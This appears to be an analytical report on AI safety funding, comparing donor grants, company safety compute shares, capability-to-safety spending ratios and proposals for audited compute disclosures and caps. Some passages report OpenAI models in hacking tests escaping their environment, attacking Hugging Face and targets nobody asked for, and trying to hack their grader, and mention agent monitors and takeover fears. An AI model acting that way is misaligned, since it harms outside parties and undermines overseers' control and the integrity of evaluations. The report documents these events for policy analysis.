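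Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, mostly through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require companies to provide the access needed. If it finds a serious risk, it can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

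Even with these powers, the Office cannot require companies to get its approval before releasing a model in Europe, so it will usually act after a release. Four months is also very little time for an investigation of this kind. The British institute has had less legal authority than the Office but has so far published far more testing.

### Why counting tests does not measure safety

A total such as "more than 40 evaluations" measures activity, and it counts a quick test of an old model the same as months of work on a new one. More than a dozen vulnerability reports on OpenAI's safeguards could mean skilled testers, weak safeguards, or both. If companies got better at protecting their models, the number of reports might fall even while the institute was doing its job well.

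The flaws were also not equally dangerous. OpenAI noted that its testers had tools and information that real attackers would lack, and that some of the flaws they found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover. Fixing a flaw that nobody else could have found reduces risk less than fixing one that criminals were about to use.

Nobody knows what the companies would have found without the institutes' help. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, and some of that work might have found the same weaknesses. Measuring the institutes' contribution would require comparing similar safeguards with and without government testing, which no company has reason to arrange.

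The time an expert needs to break a safeguard is a better measure than a count of reports, because it shows how well the safeguard works. The rise from 10 minutes to more than seven hours is therefore encouraging, but it covers only two models and one kind of misuse. An attacker who finds a closed model too difficult can also switch to an open one that is several months behind. Better safeguards on the leading models may therefore delay some misuse rather than prevent it, though the delay is still useful if governments and companies use it to prepare.

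France's institute suggested a more practical standard in its contribution to the Network's 2026 work. It advised evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision a test will inform, who will make it and what result would change it. Few published evaluations meet that standard. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, for example, contains careful scores and caveats but does not identify any decision that depended on them.

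## Estimates of total spending on safety and capability work

The government institutes receive only a small share of AI safety funding. Private donors expect to give about $1.85 billion to the field in 2026, according to figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of grant-makers. That is roughly twenty times the combined yearly budgets of the British and American institutes. AI companies also fund safety work, but outsiders can only estimate how much they spend.

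The four main ways to estimate worldwide spending are to add up grants, multiply the number of safety staff at AI companies by the cost of employing each one, count researchers, and count papers. Only the first two give sums of money.

### Adding up grants

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (Stephen McAleese, 2023) adds up the AI safety grants listed in the largest donors' public records. It defines AI safety narrowly, as research on reducing risks from advanced AI such as threats to human survival, and excludes fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs.

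McAleese updated *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* in January 2025 to cover grants made in 2024. The update listed $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy (the largest donor), $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. A reader who also included companies, other foundations and a government science agency estimated a total of $189 million but warned that this figure did not account for uncertainty.

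In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, puts its own 2024 figure at $168 million, more than two and a half times McAleese's figure for the same donor and year. The higher figure includes security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and helping new organisations start. Delays in recording grants may explain some of the rest of the gap, because Coefficient Giving adds some grants to its public database long after making them.

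All of these figures are now history. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of the previous year. Manifund's list shows other donors growing quickly as well:

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
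| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

Most of the figures in the 2026 column are plans, and some are unreliable. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, which include animal welfare.

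The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is Manifund's own estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by 1 November it had not published a list. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* describes a programme that covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on children as well as model safety. Without the foundation, the 2026 total would be $1.6 billion.

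Some money also appears twice. Coefficient Giving gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and Manifund lists BlueDot's own grants in a separate row. Manifund thinks this overlap is too small to change the overall picture. Double counting is a bigger problem in totals that combine donors, governments and companies, because all three fund the British institute's Alignment Project, which has grown from £15 million to more than £27 million.

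Grant commitments can cover several years of spending. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the UK institute's best-known hires. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. A total for 2026 may therefore include money that these groups will not spend until 2028 or 2029.

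TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected the group to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it through the global health charity GiveWell. That leaves roughly $1 billion for AI safety, biosecurity, farm animals and everything else. Either the group's plans for AI grew after Berger spoke, or it will pay out part of this year's commitments later.

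Manifund's table also leaves out Nvidia's commitment of computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Chinese funding is the largest gap in the "worldwide" totals, which mostly cover American and European donors. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the research group Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, but there are no matching figures for funding.

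### Estimating what companies spend

Companies rarely publish a safety budget, so McAleese built one up from staff numbers. The calculation for 2023 covered DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller start-up, Conjecture:

1. Estimate the size of each safety team. McAleese guessed 5 to 20 people at OpenAI and 10 to 40 at Anthropic.
2. Estimate the typical salary, such as $290,000 at OpenAI.
3. Double it to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. Tax returns from two safety nonprofits showed total expenses of 1.6 and 3.3 times wages, and two is a rough middle.
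4. Multiply the team size by the cost per person and add up the companies.

The estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese thought this was probably too low, because a company like OpenAI spends much more on computing than a nonprofit does.

Estimates based on salaries leave out spending on compute, and this omission is far more serious in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year. If OpenAI used only 1 per cent of that for safety, the cost would be $500 million, more than fifteen times McAleese's estimate for all four companies. Salary-based estimates therefore cannot show whether companies or donors now pay for more safety work.

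The estimate for universities is even weaker. McAleese's best guess was about $1 million a year, with a range from $220,000 to $64 million depending on how much loosely related academic work is included.

### Counting researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time-equivalent people worked on AI safety, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400.

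McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess. He included only teams that worked full-time on safety, so his counts for the large companies were small: 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader thought DeepMind's team alone had more than 40 people. Another was surprised by the low company figures, and McAleese agreed that people who sometimes work on safety could add a lot to the real total.

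A third reader noticed that McAleese had revised past years' figures upwards with each update, as he found people who had already been in the field for years. The reader suggested that the 2025 count might miss as much as half of the field. The true number could then be closer to 2,000, which is still small for a technology on which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

Headcounts have an advantage over grant totals because they include company and government staff. The 2025 count includes 75 people at the UK institute, 50 at the EU AI Office and 10 at the US centre.

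### Counting papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, trained a model to identify AI safety papers in a large collection of academic articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety papers appeared between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. The collection excludes papers published only in Chinese and research that companies keep private.

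ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research very broadly, as any work focused on making AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes work on biased credit scoring and on image recognition that fails in bad weather, most of which McAleese would have left out.

A newer, narrower count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), covers nearly 56,000 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The researchers used a language model to separate safety papers from work on fairness, truthfulness and general capabilities, based on every paper's title and abstract. They found that safety's share of papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 8.3 per cent in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

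For the years up to 2023, the two counts give similar shares but very different totals. The conference count includes 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, while ETO's includes 45,000 over a period one year longer, so a person could cite a careful count to describe the field as either tiny or large.

The conference data also suggest that grant totals miss a lot of research. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or donor. The researchers' universities or employers presumably paid for most of the rest. The papers were not scored for relevance to the risks that safety donors worry about, so some of that work may have little to do with those risks.

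Safety's share of published papers may not match its share of spending. A paper's subject is not a reliable guide to its cost: a theoretical paper may need one person's salary, while a large training experiment can cost millions. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best capability research secret. If they publish less of it and keep publishing safety work, safety's share of papers will rise even if spending doesn't change.

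### How the ratios range from 100 to 1 to 74,000 to 1

Online reference sites quote very different ratios of capability spending to safety spending. EA Crux Project's *AI Safety Funding Overview* puts safety funding at under 1 per cent of capability funding, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* (2026) gives 10,000 to 1.

The higher ratio, 10,000 to 1, does not fit the wiki's own estimate of safety funding, which is $150 million to $400 million a year. It would require capability spending of $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year, but all capital spending on AI was only approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Mixing years can easily produce a ratio near 10,000 to 1. Dividing $1 trillion by the roughly $81 million that McAleese found at three funds for 2024 gives about 12,000 to 1.

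Comparisons most often use capital spending as the larger number because companies announce it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The upper figure is 74,000 times the US centre's $10 million but roughly 9,000 times a British budget of about $80 million, so the choice of institute alone changes the ratio by a factor of about eight.

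Estimates of capability spending vary just as much. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts spending by five companies at up to $828 billion, which would make the American ratio of capability to safety spending about 83,000 to 1. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will take more than $7 trillion over five years. That averages more than $1.4 trillion a year, which would make the ratio more than 140,000 to 1.

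None of these figures is a ratio of capability research to safety research. Donors alone expect to give far more than either institute receives. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and they used part of that to serve customers. About half of Google's compute went to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to select the posts and advertisements people see.

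The table corrects for these problems one at a time. The first three rows use published budgets and plans, while the last three depend on assumptions.

| Comparison | Larger sum | Safety sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending and the US centre | $740 billion | $10 million | 74,000 to 1 |
| The same spending and the UK institute | $740 billion | $80 million | About 9,000 to 1 |
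| The same spending and all listed donors | $740 billion | $1.85 billion | 400 to 1 |
| Only the half that frontier developers might use | $370 billion | $1.85 billion | 200 to 1 |
| Only half of that, if the rest serves customers | $185 billion | $1.85 billion | 100 to 1 |
| The same, if 6 per cent of the research money is for safety | $174 billion | $13 billion | About 13 to 1 |

The 6 per cent in the last row is Anthropic's estimate of safety's share of its research compute, and there is no evidence that the other companies match it. The row still shows that companies' own safety work could easily be the largest part of the total. A share of compute is also not quite the same as a share of capital spending, because companies will use the chips they buy this year for several years and still use older ones. Other defensible assumptions could give ratios of 50 to 1 or 300 to 1.

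Estimates that put the ratio of capability spending to safety spending near 100 to 1 are much easier to defend than those near 10,000 to 1, which get a ratio that high only by leaving out nearly everyone who pays for safety work.

### Whether the gap is growing

Safety spending is smaller than capability spending on every one of these measures, and the dollar gap is growing. Epoch AI found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had been growing by about 70 per cent a year and that the companies expected similar growth in 2026. For the four companies planning to spend $740 billion, that would be an increase of about $300 billion in one year. Donors' expected giving rose by about $1.3 billion.

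Whether safety is also falling behind in proportion depends on the measure:

| Measure | Growth in safety | Growth in the comparison | Proportional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors' giving and large companies' capital spending, 2025 to 2026 | 3.3 times | 1.7 times | Narrowing |
| Donors' giving and OpenAI's compute bill, 2025 to 2026 | 3.3 times | About 3 times | Roughly steady |
| US centre's budget and capital spending, 2025 to 2026 | None | 1.7 times | Widening |
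| Safety researchers and capability researchers, to 2025 | 21 to 40 per cent a year | 30 to 40 per cent a year | Unclear |
| Safety's share of conference papers, 2023 to 2026 | 1.5 to 8.3 per cent | Included in the share | Narrowing |

The donor figures compare grants already made with plans, so they exaggerate the growth if some plans are not carried out. Coefficient Giving's series is more consistent and still rises about sixfold from 2024 to 2026. Capital spending growing by 70 per cent a year would only triple in that time.

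The claim that safety research is falling behind rests largely on thin evidence about headcounts. McAleese estimated that technical safety staff grew by 21 per cent a year and other safety staff by about 30 per cent. A reader replied that capability research seemed to be growing by 30 to 40 per cent, and Longterm Wiki now states that figure as fact. But McAleese's model assumed that every organisation had as many staff in its first year as it has today, which overstates past numbers and understates growth. His two published totals, 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, imply growth of about 40 per cent a year, though this is probably too high because the second count covered more organisations.

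The evidence therefore does not support a general claim that safety's share of spending is shrinking. Headcounts in 2025 reasonably suggested that it was, but the surge in donations since then suggests the opposite. The American government's contribution is a clear exception.

Much more private money may follow. Berger expects new wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, though most of this would go to causes other than AI safety. The estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion and assumed that they would give away a tenth each year. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, according to the newsletter The Counterfactual, but the pledges are not legally binding.

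In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) estimated how much of this would reach AI safety in a strict sense. In the main scenario, funding jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, the year in which Chuzeville assumes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can turn more of their shares into cash. Chuzeville estimated that the field could make good use of only about $920 million of that in the first year, because hiring and training people takes time.

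Parts of the model are already out of date. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more in 2026 than the whole field receives in 2027 in Chuzeville's scenario, although Coefficient Giving defines safety work more broadly. Anthropic has also listed its shares, as Chen noted in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (November 2026).

Donations on this scale depend on the value of the AI companies. Chen asked what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. He suspected that established donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also have much of their money in AI. Capital spending would probably fall in such a crash too, so the ratio of capability to safety spending might hardly change even as safety organisations laid off staff.

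## Company data: how much computing power goes to safety

AI companies have rarely put a number on the computing power they give to safety. OpenAI did so in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company pledged that over the next four years the team would get 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

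The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Later that month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

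The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company has added far more since. If its compute tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 7 per cent of the total after one year and about 2 per cent after two. OpenAI planned to spread that fifth over four years, so the share in any one year would have been smaller still.

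The pledge concerned one team, and OpenAI had other people working on safety, so how the company treated that team does not show its whole safety effort. Outsiders could not have checked the promise because they did not know OpenAI's total compute or how the company would calculate the fifth.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6 per cent

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of the computing power it had actually used. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, and Wheatley described the new figures as a way to help put that plan into practice. Anthropic measured how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

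Safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power used for research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026.

The total leaves out the chips that serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute is smaller. The estimate may also leave out some safety work that a company could reasonably treat as a cost of serving customers, such as filters that screen conversations for misuse.

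EconoTimes reports the percentage and its dates but no rule for classifying work that serves both safety and capability. Without that rule, another company could not be sure its own figure was comparable.

The figure also covers only one week, and training runs for large models can occupy many chips for weeks or months. If Anthropic kept its safety compute the same and doubled all its other research compute for a new training run, safety's share would fall from 6 per cent to about 3. A series of weekly figures would show whether the July week was typical.

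Safety research also usually needs less compute than frontier training, as Anthropic cautioned. A researcher might spend a month designing a test for deception and then run it in an afternoon. A company can therefore make a serious safety effort with a small share of its compute, and a few compute-heavy experiments of little value could make that share large.

According to EconoTimes's reading of the disclosure, AI-driven research and development used about 12 per cent of research and development compute in the same week, twice the 6 per cent that went to safety. The two categories may overlap, since an AI agent can also do safety research.

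The share of computing power spent on safety is a poor measure of some safety work, including the oversight covered by Anthropic's figures. One monitoring system checks what AI agents are about to do and can block dangerous actions. IT之家 reported that the system examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent.

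These numbers are more informative than the 6 per cent figure about how Anthropic supervises its agents. But a blocked action may have been harmless, and the count cannot include dangerous actions that the system missed. People read roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000, so the arrangement also relies heavily on automated systems to rank the rest correctly.

Anthropic made these estimates itself. It planned to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they could verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as these. The company also expected the numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down together, so the July share may be a poor guide to what it would do under such an agreement.

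### What the share might be worth in money

Anthropic's percentage can give a very rough idea of the money involved. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three AI companies relies on press reports for Anthropic. According to those reports, the company expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, which implies expenses of about $9.7 billion. The same reports put its spending on training models at $4.1 billion.

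Six per cent of $4.1 billion is about $250 million, nearly eight times the $32 million that McAleese estimated, mostly from salaries, for safety work at four companies in 2023. The $250 million figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the calculation applies a share from one week of 2026 to an earlier training bill, which may not cover the same work as Anthropic's research and development compute.

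### Figures from other companies

OpenAI published a different kind of figure in August 2026. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the pause to two events. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Then, on 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk.

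OpenAI's new monitoring for its riskiest work adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed for whatever it covers. That figure is the overhead on monitored work, not the share of the company's compute that goes to safety. A job that needs 100 hours of chip time would need 120 with monitoring, so monitoring would account for about 17 per cent of that job's total. If the system covered a quarter of everything OpenAI runs, monitoring would use just under 5 per cent of the company's compute. The overhead also excludes safety research unrelated to monitoring.

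| Company and date | Figure | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20 per cent, pledged over four years | Compute secured by that date, for one team |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6 per cent, used in one week | Research and development compute, for all safety work |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20 per cent, added to the cost | Compute for the work that the new monitoring covers |

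Only the Anthropic figure is an estimate of safety's share of a company's research compute. Ranking the two companies on these numbers would be unfair, since OpenAI's monitoring covers only part of its safety work.

Outside estimates do not show how much computing power goes to safety either. Epoch AI's breakdown, which also covers the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, sorts spending into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. A financial analyst can often work out what a company pays for chips, but needs its internal records to know which experiments ran on them.

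To produce a comparable figure, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab would first have to separate out their own research compute, because they share chips with very large businesses.

Companies often don't publish even the total compute they used to train each model. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urged them to start with these figures. Companies already have them and could release them almost immediately, whereas a system for reporting security incidents would take time to set up. The totals would not show how much compute goes to safety, but if they were reliable, outsiders could tell whether a fall in safety's percentage meant less safety research or only a bigger training run.

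### What counts as capability work

Westover and Sheffield, who wanted a definition of capability work that could support legal or voluntary limits on compute, set three requirements for it:

- A large cut in the compute spent on "capabilities activities" should slow AI progress substantially.
- The cut should still slow progress if companies adjust their activities to suit the definition.
- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

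The simplest rule that meets all three is to count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. Westover and Sheffield preferred a narrower rule because it would let companies use the remaining compute to improve safety and continue to give outsiders access to their models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their definition therefore exempts some narrow safety work and narrow product development. They suggested dropping either exemption if it proved too hard to judge.

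Dean and Larsen use a similar approach in their plan for limiting capability research. They give two borderline cases that show how a rule of this kind can work.

In the first case, a model answers a customer's question, which is ordinary service and does not count as capability work. But if the company later trains a model on the conversation or a paraphrase of it, the compute that produced the answer helped build a stronger model, so Dean and Larsen count it as capability compute.

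The second case is an AI agent that writes code for the company's own staff. If the code helps generate training data or improve an algorithm, the compute that runs the agent counts towards capabilities. If the agent writes code for a safety test with no significant benefit to capabilities, the compute counts towards safety. An auditor would need to know what the code was for, since the two jobs could look almost identical in a record of chip use.

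Westover and Sheffield prefer to over-count capability work because under-counting it is the worse mistake for a limit on capability research. A company can fit a wrongly included harmless project under its limit, but if the rule wrongly exempts work that speeds up AI progress, the limit may fail to slow anything.

The same preference makes the definition a poor measure of safety effort. If half of Anthropic's safety compute in July had also made its models more capable, a cautious classifier would count that half as capabilities and report 3 per cent for safety. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which makes sense for a limit on compute but would overlook a lot of safety research.

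Anthropic's 6 per cent therefore cannot be used as it stands in a scheme built on this definition. Work outside "capabilities activities" is also broader than safety work, since it can include product development. A company could report a large share of non-capability research and still do little to make its models safer.

### Disclosures that outsiders can check

Several researchers want AI companies to report compute figures regularly and outsiders to verify them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed this as a first step towards "pacing", meaning any action that delays the arrival of AI systems with a given level of capability. Companies would report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and independent auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support.

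Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs such disclosures, even if the plan does not limit compute directly. For example, if a company promised to wait before using a new model in its own research, an auditor would still need to know how the company was using its chips in the meantime. Lifland expressed only medium confidence in the overall argument.

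Dean and Larsen, who work with Lifland at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, set out a more detailed process:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, what kind of chip it used and for how long.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip can do far more work than an hour on an old one.
3. AI systems and staff classify each job as capability work or something else, and the company estimates how much of its compute was idle.
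4. The company publishes the result, and an independent auditor verifies it.

Dean and Larsen imagine a report every two weeks. It would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capability work. A project's chance of selection would be proportional to the compute it used, so with 30 draws, a project that used a tenth of the non-capability compute would come up about three times on average. Readers could then judge whether the biggest exempt projects were really non-capability work.

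The company would publish the reports through a channel where false statements carry penalties. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires from large developers. They want to move the reports as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They expect that a chief executive and board who could be liable for a false figure would want their own staff to check it first.

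Companies could still manipulate the disclosures, and Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of a company's compute, the method could confirm a cut in capability research from two-thirds of compute to a fifth, but it would be much too imprecise to show whether safety research had grown from 6 per cent to 8.

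### A cap on capability research

Anthropic, in its September disclosure, discussed reserving resources for safety and limiting the share that AI research agents can use, but it did not set a ceiling on its total compute. Dean and Larsen would cap the share of compute that goes to capability work. Their invented company shows what would happen to the rest:

| Use of compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
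|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Customer use that later feeds training | 2 per cent | About 1 per cent |
| Other customer use | 19 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Filters and monitors for misuse | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Idle | 7 per cent | 7 per cent |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so capability work falls from 66 per cent of compute to 20. Most of the freed compute, about 32 of the 46 percentage points, goes to customers. The share for research with little effect on capabilities nearly triples, but this is a gain of only 7 points.

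A cap on capabilities is thus a different policy from a minimum share for safety. The invented company expands both its safety filters and its non-capability research, but a real one could meet the same cap by selling all the spare compute to customers. It would then earn money from chips it could no longer use for capability research. Anyone whose main aim is more safety research would need to add a separate requirement.

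Dean and Larsen estimate that a tighter cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. By this they mean an extremely rapid acceleration in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors. They call the estimate rough. They say they published the plan quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

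A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Capping capability work at 15 per cent of a company's compute, down from 66 per cent, leaves it with less than a quarter of the compute it would have had. If the company's total compute tripled every year, its capability research would stay about 16 months behind where it would have been without the cap. For a company that started at 40 per cent, the delay would be about 11 months.

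This calculation treats compute as the only driver of progress. Researchers can also find better algorithms, and a company with fewer chips for experiments would have a strong reason to choose its experiments more carefully. AI agents that do research could make the remaining compute more productive, but they need compute themselves, so a cap might slow their research more than research by people. The effect also depends on how many companies take part, since a developer outside the scheme could continue at full speed.

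Dean and Larsen think one year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking power from people. They want governments to use the time to put a more durable policy in place, possibly an international agreement. Even before any cap exists, a company that chose to slow down could use the audited disclosures to prove it to competitors and the public, which might make others more willing to follow. If a government later required a slowdown, it could build on a process that companies had already tested.

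The case for disclosures comes from a small group. Lifland, Westover and Sheffield all thank Larsen for comments on their drafts, so their broad agreement should not count as independent support. The practical claims about auditing will remain uncertain until a company tries the whole process.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a conditional version with no fixed start date. Policymakers would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would then have incentives to move resources out of the risky research. This approach avoids slowing research that turns out to be safe, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a company has passed a threshold.

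Under IFP's plan, companies could use the resources either to make automated research safer or to spread existing AI more widely, through new applications and more compute for users. The safety option includes work to help society withstand harm from AI as well as work on the models themselves. As with Dean and Larsen's cap, a company could therefore comply without adding any compute to safety research.

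## Arguments for and against tying safety spending to capability spending

People who want safety spending to keep pace with capability spending usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. AI systems can do more harm as they become more capable.
2. Learning to make them safe takes time, people and money, and better models do not bring that knowledge automatically.
3. Companies spend too little on safety because other people would suffer much of the harm.
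4. Preventing severe harm is worth some loss of speed and profit.
5. Funding for safety work should therefore grow along with funding for capability work.

The first three are empirical claims, the fourth is a value judgement and the fifth is the conclusion.

The claim that potential harm grows with capability is well supported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei cited the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work, but did little damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more skilled agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one person's forecast, but the reasoning is sound because the same fault does more damage in a more capable system. Better safeguards can offset this.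 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

Making models more capable solves only some safety problems. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) noted that some kinds of robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in new situations, improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. They concluded that safety needs dedicated research. The UK institute's later tests fit this view, because the strength of a model's safeguards depended much more on the company's effort than on the model's capability.

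The evidence on companies' incentives is mixed. In September 2026 Mills reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. Amodei thinks competition can also reward safety. He wrote that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that rival companies take more interest in the practice when recruits tell them this. He is describing his own company. Such pressure probably works best for practices that outsiders can see.

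Legal liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Amodei wants to keep liability but does not think it is enough, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One reason it is not enough is that a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company owns.

How much speed and profit to give up for safety is a question of values, but writers often mix it with estimates. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". This claim combines a forecast of how bad each mistake would be with a judgement about how much weight to give an unlikely disaster.

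The four premises together do not determine what share of spending safety should get. If safety and capability budgets both triple every year, safety's share stays where it started, even if that was 6 per cent. The share should rise if danger grows faster than spending, but it could fall if most safety knowledge carries over from one model to the next.

### The call for one-third

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Bengio and 24 co-authors, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, released a paper calling on large technology companies and public funding bodies to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

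"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 paper in Science, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethics. The paper described this as comparable to their funding for capabilities, though a company that gave safety exactly a third could still spend twice as much on everything else. It argued from the imbalance between the two, citing estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety while investment in training the best models tripled every year. It did not calculate the fraction, and nothing in its argument favours a third over a quarter or a half, so "one-third" is best read as a call for a very large change.

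The call also covers more than many counts of safety spending include. Its list of problems includes reducing bias, assessing risks to society and defending against AI-enabled attacks, as well as making models honest and understanding how they work inside. A company that spent a third of its research budget on that list might report much less safety spending under McAleese's narrow definition.

Later proposals for a fixed share use other fractions and units. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to use at least 25 per cent of all their compute for published safety research and at least 70 per cent to serve outside customers. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research, so safety research would get at least five times as much. Under the one-third call, safety could get half as much as capability work.

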